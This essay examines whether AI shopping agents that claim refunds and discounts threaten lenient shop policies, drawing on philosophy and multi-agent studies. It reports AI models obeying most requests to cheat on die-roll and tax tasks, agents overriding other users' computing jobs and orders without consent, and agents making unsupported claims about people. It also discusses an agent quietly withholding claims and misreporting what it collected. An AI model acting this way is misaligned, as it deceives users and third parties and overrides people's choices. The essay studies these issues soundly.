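Most people who miss a refund or discount don't seem to be holding back for other customers' sake. In Rodemeier's furniture experiment, far fewer buyers got the discount when they had to paste in a code than when it was automatic. If people had skipped the code for other shoppers' sake, they would have had the same reason to refuse the automatic discount. Many credit card holders didn't know which benefits their cards had. These people resemble neither group of holidaymakers in the fishing experiment,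 because they want what is on offer but don't know about it or don't get round to claiming it, so their failure to claim isn't a contribution to a joint enterprise.

People who don't claim may still bear a burden, because their higher payments can fund other customers' refunds. But they don't know they are doing this, and the shop set the price, so they have grounds to complain about the pricing but only a weak claim that other customers should hold back from claiming. *Political Obligation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar difficulty for governments. Simmons argued that citizens tend to see public services as something they buy from the state with their taxes, not as the product of one another's cooperation. That view is even more natural for a refund that came with a purchase.

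Some defenders of the fair play principle think people can be obliged to help provide a good they never accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Klosko requires that the good be worth the burden on those who help provide it, that its benefits and burdens be fairly distributed, and that people need it for a satisfactory life. These conditions cover public order but not a $12 refund on a toaster.

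The argument from fair play is stronger where customers deliberately hold back. Embarrassment is part of the hassle of claiming, and a person who would feel greedy asking for $5 over a lukewarm soup may be following a norm that most people share. The potter's regulars might keep a slightly chipped mug because they want her to stay in business. Someone whose agent complains about every trivial flaw takes advantage of other customers' restraint in both cases. A survey could show how common this restraint is by asking people who passed up a benefit whether they forgot it, found it too much trouble or thought it wrong to ask.

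### The harm in a single claim

Even if claimants owe no restraint to people who forget to claim, they might have a reason not to help destroy a policy that others use. But no single claim seems to matter. Derek Parfit's best-known example of this problem appears in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023). Ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst, and each of ten thousand people nearby can add a pint of water to a cart that will be shared among the men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, which seems too little to ease anyone's thirst, but all the pints together would relieve it.

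Parfit thought that harms and benefits could count even when nobody notices them. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan finds this hard to accept for pain, since a pain that feels no worse does not seem to be worse. He argues that many cases are different, because most acts change nothing but one triggers a large change. For example, a butcher might order another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one chicken then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so her expected effect is one chicken.

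The invented shop can be treated in the same way. Suppose one claim in 3,333 makes the shop end its promise, which costs other claimants $7,200 a year. Dividing $7,200 by 3,333 gives an expected harm of $2.16, so a claim that brings its user $12 carries about $2 of expected harm to others. This rests on four assumptions:

- the claimant has no idea how close the shop is to ending the promise;
- the promise would otherwise have lasted one more year;
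- only people who claim by hand lose anything, and they make 600 claims of $12 a year;
- customers get nothing in exchange for the promise, such as a lower price.

The figure is sensitive to all of them. The expected harm exceeds $12 if the promise would have lasted more than about five and a half years. It also reaches $12 after only one year if we count all $40,000 of refunds the shop was paying at the break-even point, instead of only the $7,200 that went to people claiming by hand.

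Better information can have the opposite effect. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. Someone who knows this and buys one shirt has almost no chance of affecting production, and would be wrong to assume that each sale leads to one more shirt being made on average.

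Before agents, the invented shop was in much the same position. Claims were steady at about 600 a year, so one more claim had practically no chance of being the 3,333rd, and its expected harm was close to zero. Unlike Kagan's butcher, who reaches a new trigger every 25 sales, the shop can end its promise only once. A single claim is risky only when the total is near the limit, as it might be for a few months while agents are spreading.

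The $2 of risk also leaves out the shop's $12 loss. If we count the owners' money equally, the refund only moves $12 from them to the customer, and the $2 of risk makes the claim a small net loss. But the same calculation would count against almost any successful haggling that carried a slight risk to others, so it is a very demanding test to apply to ordinary shopping.

Nefsky instead argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without being the one that makes the difference. A pint of water may help relieve the men's thirst even if they would feel the same without it. Likewise, each refund could help lead a manager to end the promise, although no single refund would change her mind.

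She also explains why it isn't enough to say that a claimant joined the group that ended the policy. If the claim didn't contribute to that result, it is hard to see what is wrong with joining. Nor does it matter that a harmful group *could* have formed. Walking down a quiet street isn't wrong just because the whole city doing so at once would cause a deadly crush. Much the same reasoning applies to someone who claims by hand from a shop with 600 claims a year, but not to someone who claims while thousands of agents are doing so, because the harmful group then exists.

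Nefsky's approach fits trust better than Kagan's, because employees probably become suspicious of complaints gradually, with no single email causing the change. But Nefsky's approach gives no figure to compare with the $12, so it is a stronger reason to take some care with trivial complaints than to give up a published refund.

### When a developer decides for everyone

These puzzles about tiny contributions mostly disappear when an agent's developer chooses its default. If every customer of the invented shop uses the agent, a setting that claims refunds automatically raises take-up from 4% to 90%, adding 12,900 claims. The shop could absorb only 2,733 more before the promise became unprofitable, so the developer can't argue, as a single customer can, that their choice made no difference to whether the promise survived.

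The question "What if everyone felt free to do that?" is also no longer hypothetical, because a developer who sets an agent's default chooses a rule for everyone who uses it, including people who would never have thought of claiming.

Most developers will serve only some of a shop's customers. The promise becomes unprofitable when about 21% of customers have agents that claim automatically. Suppose five developers each serve 5%. If one of them turned on automatic claiming, claims would rise from 600 to 1,245, which the shop could easily afford. Four would raise them to 3,180, just under the number that makes the promise unprofitable, and five would raise them to 3,825. Each developer could truthfully say that its own users' claims were affordable by themselves, but the promise would still be profitable if any one of the five had left automatic claiming off. This is still a collective problem,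 but it is shared by five firms that can study their own effect on claims, which thousands of individual shoppers couldn't do.

A default also applies at every shop at once. If all of one store's customers began claiming by hand, that store might drop its promise, and shoppers could go elsewhere. A widely used agent could make the same promise unprofitable across a whole market within months. Three large card issuers dropped price protection in about two years, and the apps involved had far fewer users than the most popular AI models have now.

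Automatic claiming may still be the right default, because its benefits to customers grow along with the harm. In the first year, the 12,900 extra claims would give customers $154,800 that they were entitled to. If the shop then ended the promise, people who claimed by hand would lose $7,200 a year, so their losses would take more than 21 years to reach $154,800. As with a single claim, the shop pays for the gain, and it may recover some of the money by raising prices for all its customers. However, a developer who sets a default can be expected to know more than a single shopper. Nobody would expect a shopper to estimate a store's break-even point before claiming $12, but a company that files thousands of claims a week can see which offers are shrinking and which firms are too small to cope.

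### Whether the end of a policy is a loss

These arguments all assume that customers lose something valuable when a policy ends. A village clearly loses something when the fish stock in its lake collapses, but a refund promise only transfers money, which still exists after the promise ends.

At 3,333 claims, the invented shop pays out $40,000 a year. If it ended the refunds and used that money to lower prices, each of its 100,000 items would be 40 cents cheaper. A customer who buys four items a year would save $1.60, but one who used to claim a refund each year would also lose $12. If inattentive customers were funding these payouts, ending the refunds stops an unfair transfer, and agents have helped those customers by making it too expensive to continue.

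This reply is strong for discount codes and price-drop refunds, but it depends on the shop cutting its prices. Dropping the promise saves the shop the refunds, but the shop also loses the $40,000 of profit from customers the promise attracted. It can afford to cut prices by the full 40 cents only if the lower prices win as much business as the promise did.

Those customers may also have valued the reassurance the promise gave them. Some of that reassurance was false if shoppers overestimated how likely they were to claim, as participants did in Tasoff and Letzler's experiment, and losing it does them little harm. But a buyer who knew she would check the price, and bought a washing machine today because of the promise, loses real protection.

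The reply is much weaker for free returns, because a small price cut can't replace the insurance they give to people who have trouble finding clothes that fit. It fails almost completely for goodwill refunds that firms grant on trust. If a delivery company starts to demand a photograph and a signed statement for every complaint about a cold dinner, it might use the savings to lower its prices by a few cents, but a customer with a genuine complaint and no photograph would still get nothing.

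## How do AI agents act when their user's gain costs others?

Whether agents make lenient policies unsustainable depends partly on how they act when helping their user harms other people. No published experiment seems to have tested this with returns, trials, codes or refunds. A direct test would give an agent the chance to make a claim its user hardly needs, and vary how much the claim costs the shop or its other customers.

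A few studies come close to testing this. The assistants in Huang and Xiao's car rental simulation cancelled an unwanted charge almost every time, but nobody would expect them to hold back from that. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) told web agents to sign the user up for a news site if it had a free trial, and to look for coupon codes. The study examined how agents respond to online ads, so it doesn't show whether they would decline a free trial the user never meant to pay for.

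*StoreBench* (2026) tested agents as sellers rather than buyers, in a simulated shop whose rules had gaps. Republishing a withdrawn product avoided the listing fee, and agents did this 201 times across 38 trials. Another gap let a shop settle a return by refunding 80% of the price without hurting its reliability score. The count of relistings doesn't show whether the agents were looking for loopholes or just relisting products as usual.

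The remaining evidence is indirect because it comes from experiments on shared resources, economic games and cheating, each of which only partly resembles a refund claim.

### Sharing a budget, a calendar or a food order

The most realistic experiments on agents with different users are in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where several people wanted something from the same limited supply. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers the machines that check code before a release, patients a full clinic calendar, and groups a food order or a travel booking. In each scenario, one agent served everybody or each person had their own agent. Only some of the separate agents could message each other.

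Separate agents did worse in all four settings, even when they could message each other. The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models in three of the settings.

| Setting and measure of success | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
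| Code release: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one person in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

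Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messages mattered much less at the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes. For four of the five models, clinic teams without messages did at least as well as those with them.

Much of the gap came from poor coordination. In teams of four sharing a computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. At the clinic, Sonnet 5 often put urgent patients on a waiting list or gave them self-care advice instead of moving a routine appointment. In the shared orders, agents often checked out before reading their messages. The request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had it in view in only 47% to 67%.

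Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule. If selfishness had caused most of these failures, reading the messages would have made little difference.

OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did it. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group may have gained at the affected user's expense. In the shared orders, agents made changes against another user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model.

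In over half of the Claude teams' runs with shared orders, an agent said something about a person that its information did not support. If an agent did this in a complaint, it would make an honest claim false, perhaps without its user's knowledge. The exact rate is uncertain because another Claude model identified the fabrications, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.

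These experiments can't show whether an agent would leave a refund unclaimed for the sake of other customers. The agents in them knew that several people wanted the same budget or appointments, and one person's gain was often another's immediate loss. But an agent claiming $12 from the invented shop doesn't see the other customers or the point at which the shop would end its promise.

### Agents that leave capacity unused

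Groups of agents can also take too little. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of 16 agents one computing job to finish before a deadline. Each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could process six jobs a round when working, and server B could process two. Server A broke down and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

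In one test, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 had a reminder of the rules but no information that server A might recover, and none of them tried A. Once they saw a record of a successful request, with nine jobs left, all nine agents chose A. It completed six jobs while server B stood idle, although the two servers could have completed eight between them. The same thing happened in all 24 runs in which Haiku had both the record and a note explaining that A could recover.

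Selfishness doesn't explain this result. With the other eight agents at A, an agent that cared only about its own job should have gone to B, where it was certain to succeed, instead of taking a two-in-three chance at A. The agents had the same information and drew the same conclusion from it. Giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread the requests more evenly in two other models.

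Copies of one shopping agent could similarly respond to a price drop all at once, and a shop that expected a few refund claims could get thousands in a day. Agents may also miss benefits that their information doesn't mention. For example, an agent that relies on published terms might never ask for a goodwill refund. Both predictions are a large extrapolation from servers to shops, but they suggest that agents could claim some offers heavily and neglect others.

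### Fishing from the same lake

Earlier experiments tested restraint more directly. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents, all running the same model, fish from one lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses.

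Five agents fishing a lake that holds 100 tons of fish can each catch 10 tons a month forever, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If each catches 12 tons instead, the 40 tons left grow to only 80. After a second month at that rate, the stock is down to 40 tons, and the agents empty the lake in the third month.

The instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, made the resource last all 12 months in 53% of runs. Most models used it up within a month or two.

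The researchers then told each agent that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. With this warning, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The warning prompted the models to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, but it also gave them the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to calculate. Models that were worse at calculating this amount also tended to exhaust the resource sooner, so many failures may have come from poor foresight. An agent claiming refunds would seldom have a comparable figure.

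Later studies found that stronger models did better. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment and found that large models could preserve the lake with or without the extra sentence, while small ones needed it. They ran each set-up only three times in this part of the study. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason through problems did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

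Newer models still often fail when conditions are harder. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, several of them small versions, in a fishery where each agent needed seven units of fish a round to survive. When fish were plentiful, groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. The survival rate rose to 75% when agents could also write and vote on binding rules, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When there was just enough fish for everyone, only 5% of groups succeeded, whether or not they could make rules.

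The wording of the instructions could matter a lot. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from the group, and changing one sentence of the prompt could move approval from 2.5% to 91%. A model's behaviour in one fishing experiment is therefore a poor guide to what it would do in a shop with different instructions.

### Games in which taking always pays

Overfishing soon hurts the agent that does it, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back if it thinks ahead. Claiming a refund is different, because the user gets $12 now and probably loses little if the shop later ends its promise. Public goods games are a closer match, because each player does best by keeping their money, whatever the others do, while the group does best if everybody contributes.

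In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and its members then split it equally. If all seven gave everything, each got back 32 tokens. But each token an agent contributed to a pool of seven returned only 0.23 tokens to that agent. Agents could also choose a version of the game in which members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

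The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, contributed five tokens or fewer 69% and 51% of the time, respectively. The four models without special reasoning training never gave that little. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, did so between 0% and 30% of the time, depending on its reasoning setting.

This may seem to conflict with the fishing experiments, where reasoning models did better. One explanation is that reasoning helps an agent work out the consequences of its choice. That favours restraint when a lake is about to run out of fish, but it can favour keeping the tokens in a game that rewards free-riding. Refunds reward the same kind of calculation as the token game, at least for one user at a time.

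In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested six newer models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the agents played once, without contracts or a mediator, every model chose the selfish option every time. But they were following instructions to pursue selfish goals, so this doesn't show that they would be selfish otherwise. They cooperated much more when they could make contracts to pay each other or let a mediator decide for them. Shoppers' agents currently have no such arrangements.

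*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the set-up most like a market full of shopping agents. Its agents were anonymous and could not communicate, and each followed a strategy fixed in advance. Three small, recent models wrote these strategies under prompts to be either selfish or concerned for the group. In a public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies cooperated 67% of the time with the group-minded prompt and 9% with the selfish one.

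Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the settings of people earning more than they did. In groups of four, the public goods game ended 65% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, it ended only 4% of the way, and 89% of users had chosen selfish assistants. A shopper whose agent passes up refunds could likewise see her friends doing better and change its settings. The simulation probably overstates the pressure to switch, since its users cared only about their earnings and could change settings without effort or expense.

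Another game in the study resembles the invented shop's promise. A group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute, and further contributions are wasted. Group-minded assistants contributed more than necessary. An agent told to consider other customers might also be too cautious and not claim refunds the shop could easily afford.

### What "get me the best deal" might permit

An agent can be honest or dishonest however much it claims. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiments on honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a simple computer program.

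The way people instructed the program strongly affected how honest they were. In two studies of 597 and 801 people, about 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who had to specify which number to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When people chose examples for the program to learn from, about 50% chose honest ones. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial made cheating easier because people did not have to say how the program should cheat.

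The 15% figure should be read with care because the study counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. People were also more honest when they wrote instructions in ordinary language. In a further study, 390 people wrote such instructions for both human and AI agents, and they classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. The share was not significantly higher for AI agents than for human ones.

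The agents differed much more in how they responded. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. About half of the people who received such requests refused, although they would have earned more by obeying. In a second task, people reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across both tasks, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating.

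The instruction "Get me the best deal" resembles the profit end of the dial, because it sets a goal without saying which methods are acceptable. The user may want a valid promotional code, or may not want to know how the agent gets the money. Suppose the deadline for a price-drop refund passed yesterday. An honest agent would report that no refund was due, but one that pursued only the goal might give the shop a false purchase date.

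Lying was the only way to earn more in the die-roll task, but a shopping agent can often save money honestly. The experiments therefore did not measure how many truthful claims an agent would make. The AI models tested were also several generations older than today's, so the 98% is not an estimate for current agents.

An agent told to seek the lowest price may not press as hard as possible. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyer agents to get the lowest price they could within a budget, then had them haggle with seller agents over cars, electronics and homes. The buyers gave in more readily when their budgets were large, although their instructions were the same. Some spent more than their users had allowed. An agent with a vague instruction might therefore make a doubtful claim for one customer and miss a valid one for another.

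A user who wants only honest claims can say so. Köbis and colleagues tested several warnings against cheating, and general reminders about fairness often failed. The most effective warning was a direct ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions.

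## What should an agent do when its user wants every offer claimed?

Few users will spell out which claims they consider honest. Most will say something like "get back whatever I'm owed" and leave the agent to decide whether that includes $5 for lukewarm soup. Its decision will depend on its default, which is how it behaves without more specific instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents on how they want their models to treat users and everyone else.

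### What the developers have written down

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models. It calls the people Claude acts for its principals, and says that Claude should also care about other people's interests. When a user wants a refund, the user is a principal and the shop is the other side in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests".

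Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, such as pretending to like an unwelcome present, so Claude should not write that its user was "deeply disappointed" by a dinner she enjoyed. But it can ask a shop for $12 without presenting the shop's case for keeping the money.

The shop's other customers take no part in the negotiation. The closest guidance on them is an exercise for requests from people Claude can't identify, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send the same message and chooses the response that would work best across all of them. Each choice then works like a policy. The exercise is most useful for dangerous requests, where a few senders may mean harm. With refunds, nearly every sender is honest, and the problem is how many there are. Askell and colleagues also describe Claude as being in an "unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people.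 They use this to explain why one lie could damage trust in Claude, but don't discuss what thousands of truthful claims might do.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values behind the new version include minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and "care", which includes attending to the circumstances of the people it affects and following relevant social norms. These values could give an agent reasons to limit its claims under the potter's returns policy. But OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites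 its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

One of those rules concerns side effects. The earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users "as well as non-users", and users could not override that rule. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the new version lets users explicitly override the section on side effects. The 2025 examples of side effects were things like purchases, emails and deleted files, which are much more immediate than a shop's decision to end its refunds a year later.

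The 2025 version also barred models from enforcing morality, or from trying to benefit humanity directly unless told to. An agent that quietly left refunds unclaimed to protect other customers would come close to doing both. Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy. His main complaint about the new one is that in many of its examples, several reasons point to the same answer, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

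Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to the problem in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They treat alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these over another. It might favour its user by leaving everyone else worse off, or favour society by unduly limiting what its user can do. These are the two ways a shopping agent can go wrong, but the paper gives no measure of what is disproportionate for a $12 refund.

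### Four defaults and five requests

An agent's developer could choose any of these defaults:

- **Claim everything.** The agent makes every truthful claim that the terms allow.
- **Follow the purpose.** It claims only when the request fits what the offer is for.
- **Explain and ask.** It tells the user how the claim affects other people, then does as she chooses.
- **Spare small firms.** It claims freely from large firms and holds back with small ones.

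The table applies them to five requests, assuming that the promotional code is limited to one use per customer.

| Request | Claim everything | Follow the purpose | Explain and ask | Spare small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect forgotten price-drop refunds | Yes | Yes | User decides | From large shops |
| Cancel a trial on its first day | Yes | Yes, if she might have subscribed | User decides | Yes |
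| Order three sizes and return two | Yes | Yes | User decides | From large shops |
| Make new email addresses to reuse a code | No | No | No | No |
| Ask for a courtesy credit every week | Yes | Only after a real problem | User decides | From large companies |

The email addresses are the easiest case, because they evade a stated limit by deceiving the shop. Under "explain and ask", the agent must not offer the user this choice, because the user can't give permission to deceive somebody else. The defaults would differ only if the shop offered a code to every address that joined its mailing list, with no limit per person. Under "claim everything", the agent would then create ten addresses for one user. "Follow the purpose" would rule this out, because the shop wants ten different readers.

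At a large clothes shop, an agent following any of the defaults would also order three sizes, unless it asks the user and she changes her mind. A good agent could do better by comparing the shop's measurements with clothes she has kept and ordering only two sizes. If each return costs the shop $15, this saves the shop $15 and leaves her one less item to send back.

The forgotten refunds show a weakness in "follow the purpose". A price-drop promise can't have persuaded a customer to buy if she had never heard of it, so on a strict reading, her agent should not claim the refund. That would be odd, because the shop promised the money to every buyer, and the customers who lost out would be the ones who most needed an agent.

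The rule "spare small firms" also works poorly here. If a small shop promises a $12 refund, the customer gains exactly what the shop loses, and it is hard to see why she should give up the money because the shop is small. The potter complained that her loss was out of proportion to her customer's benefit. An agent could look for that kind of mismatch directly instead of judging by the firm's size.

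Cancelling a trial immediately is sensible if the service keeps it running until the end date, which the agent should check first. The agent shouldn't leave an unwanted subscription in place to spare a small firm, since the user would then pay for it every month. The two approaches differ earlier, when the user tells the agent to start every free trial it can find. An agent that follows a "claim everything" rule would start them all, while one that follows the purpose of the offers would ask whether the user might ever pay, at least where each trial costs the firm a lot to provide.

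The defaults differ most on the weekly credit. At $5 a time, it is worth $260 a year, far more than most people could collect in price-drop refunds. "Claim everything the terms allow" gives no useful answer, because a favour has no terms and nothing forbids asking for one every day. "Spare small firms" permits the request if the delivery company is big enough, but the company's size doesn't justify complaining about a dinner the user enjoyed. "Follow the purpose" gives the best answer, which is that the agent should ask for a credit when something went wrong and the user minded. If her dinner really arrives cold every week, she may complain every week.

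### Does restraint wrong the user?

A user who asked for every offer may object if her agent decides to skip some. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life. They also want it to avoid failings such as refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, moralising when nobody asked for ethical guidance, and giving watered-down help without saying so.

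When an agent skips a refund for the sake of other customers, it overrides its user's choice. In a service she pays for, she may like this even less than paternalism, which would override her choice for her own good. It is worse if the agent says it collected everything when it left $12 behind, because she then also loses the chance to claim the money herself. An agent that holds back should therefore list what it didn't claim and how she can claim it.

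That seems to favour "explain and ask", but the explanation can easily become a nuisance. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. A user shown a paragraph about other customers before every $12 refund will soon stop reading it.

An honest explanation would also give the user little reason to hold back, since one more claim at a large shop will almost certainly change nothing. If agents ask each user separately, they are asking people who can't individually affect whether the offer lasts.

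Explaining the harm to the user works much better when one order visibly harms one person. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Model Spec that lets a model point out consequences a user may have overlooked, but says it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has made. Before ordering six mugs from a potter, an agent could mention that the potter appears to work alone and would pay the postage on any returns. The user might then ask for a photograph of the glazes in daylight. If she still wants all six, most developers would probably want the agent to order them, because the potter offered free returns.

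### Whom does a restrained agent serve?

An assistant may go easy on shops because its developer profits from them. The developer might take a commission on sales, sell advertising or run its own marketplace, and could describe the assistant's restraint as consideration for others. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The 2025 Model Spec likewise banned models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model providers. That ban does not cover a shop's profit, so an agent could follow it and still protect the margins of a retailer that pays the business running the agent.

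The problem is clearest when a retailer builds its own shopping assistant on someone else's model. Anthropic calls such a business an operator and lets it restrict what Claude does, so a shop could reasonably limit its assistant to questions about products. But Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) doesn't allow operators to withhold information from users in ways that damage their interests, and it says Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with. A customer who asks whether she is owed a refund should therefore at least learn that she has to ask elsewhere, but a customer who doesn't know to ask may never hear about the refund.

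Outsiders could test whether an assistant favors shops that pay its developer by giving it identical claims against those shops and against shops that don't pay, then comparing how many it files. An assistant that limits its claims out of concern for other customers should file at the same rate against both groups of shops.

### Would users switch to a greedier agent?

A developer that limits what its agent claims may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, most users ended up with selfish assistants after copying people who earned more. OpenAI relied on a milder form of this pressure in its 2025 Model Spec, which gave developers broad freedom partly because the company expected those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users to be less competitive. Such competition helps protect users from assistants that do too little for them, but it also puts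 developers at a disadvantage if their agents leave offers unclaimed out of consideration for others.

The strength of the pressure depends on which claims the agent gives up. If someone buys four items a year from the invented shop, an agent that collects price-drop refunds gets them about $6 a year more than they would get by claiming by hand at the usual rate. Few people would change assistants over that. The weekly credits are worth 40 times as much, so a developer whose agent leaves them unclaimed is more likely to lose users, even though that restraint is the easiest to justify.

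That $260 may not last. A delivery company that receives a complaint every week will eventually stop paying or close the account. An agent known for complaining only about real problems might get the user more over several years, particularly if it identified itself and firms learned to pay its claims without argument. No evidence yet shows that firms would reward an agent's reputation like this. If they did, asking for fewer favours would be in the user's interest, and a developer could advertise that restraint.

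### What an agent can't know

Two of the defaults need information that an agent often lacks. Firms keep take-up rates private, so an agent can't tell whether it is making the 600th claim or the 3,333rd.

Purpose is harder still, because one offer can have several, and some are unflattering. If a shop profits from a discount code mainly through people who fail to use it, as Rodemeier concluded, an agent that respected that purpose would not enter the code. Following an offer's purpose is therefore defensible only if the firm would be willing to state that purpose to its customers. A shop could say openly that its free returns are for clothes that don't fit, but not that its 10% discount is meant to profit from people who forget to use it.

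A company's size is easier to observe, but misleading. The potter may sell through a huge marketplace, and a food delivery company may charge a refund to the family restaurant that cooked the meal. If agents claimed less from small brands, large retailers would also gain from looking small. A clothing group, for example, could sell through 20 small brands.

These gaps are a much bigger problem for an agent that tries to judge each claim by itself than for one that follows a rule based on what it can see, such as the written terms, what the user has told it, and how many times it has already asked.

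### How far an agent is like a lawyer

Lawyers have long had to combine loyalty to a client with limits that protect other people. A lawyer may enforce a contract against someone poorer than her client without considering whether that person can afford it, but she may not lie to the other side or help her client commit fraud. American rules of professional conduct let her raise moral considerations when she advises her client, but the client decides what to pursue.

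Applied to shopping, this approach is close to "claim everything", except that the agent advises the user when an order would do obvious harm. It also fits how Anthropic wants Claude to negotiate. The agent would collect the refund, refuse to create the email addresses and mention the potter's postage.

The comparison with lawyers fails in at least two ways. Lawyers can be partisan because the other side may have a lawyer too, and a judge hears both. When an agent complains to a delivery company about cold soup, there is no opposing lawyer or judge, and the company can't check whether the soup was cold. Legal fees also keep small disputes out of court, whereas an agent can complain for free. No client would pay a lawyer $300 an hour to complain about soup, so the profession has had little need for a rule on trivial claims.

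The biggest difference between an agent and a lawyer is in how they handle conflicts of interest. A lawyer generally can't act for one client against another, but a popular agent may serve thousands of customers of the same shop. Some want every refund collected now. Others buy expensive things but rarely claim, and would rather the shop still offered refunds when the price of their washing machine drops. The agent can be loyal to each customer in a single claim, but its developer can't satisfy all of them with one default. In choosing that default, the developer is more like a lawyer in a class action, who has to consider how a settlement affects every member of the group. However, a court usually has to approve a class action settlement, while no one approves an agent's default.

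### Who should set the default?

Only users know whether they disliked a soup or might pay for a service after the trial. OpenAI already gives users a good deal of control over its always-on agents, called dots. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give dots goals, define what the agents can do on their own and can set preferences through "Custom Rules". A user could presumably write a rule such as "collect any published refund, but never complain unless I do".

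Most people won't write such a rule. Customers who leave unwanted subscriptions running for months are unlikely to adjust the settings of an agent that seems to work, so whoever chooses the default settings will largely decide which offers get claimed. A developer could reduce its own influence by asking users one short question at set-up about whether the agent should collect published refunds always, only after checking with them, or never.

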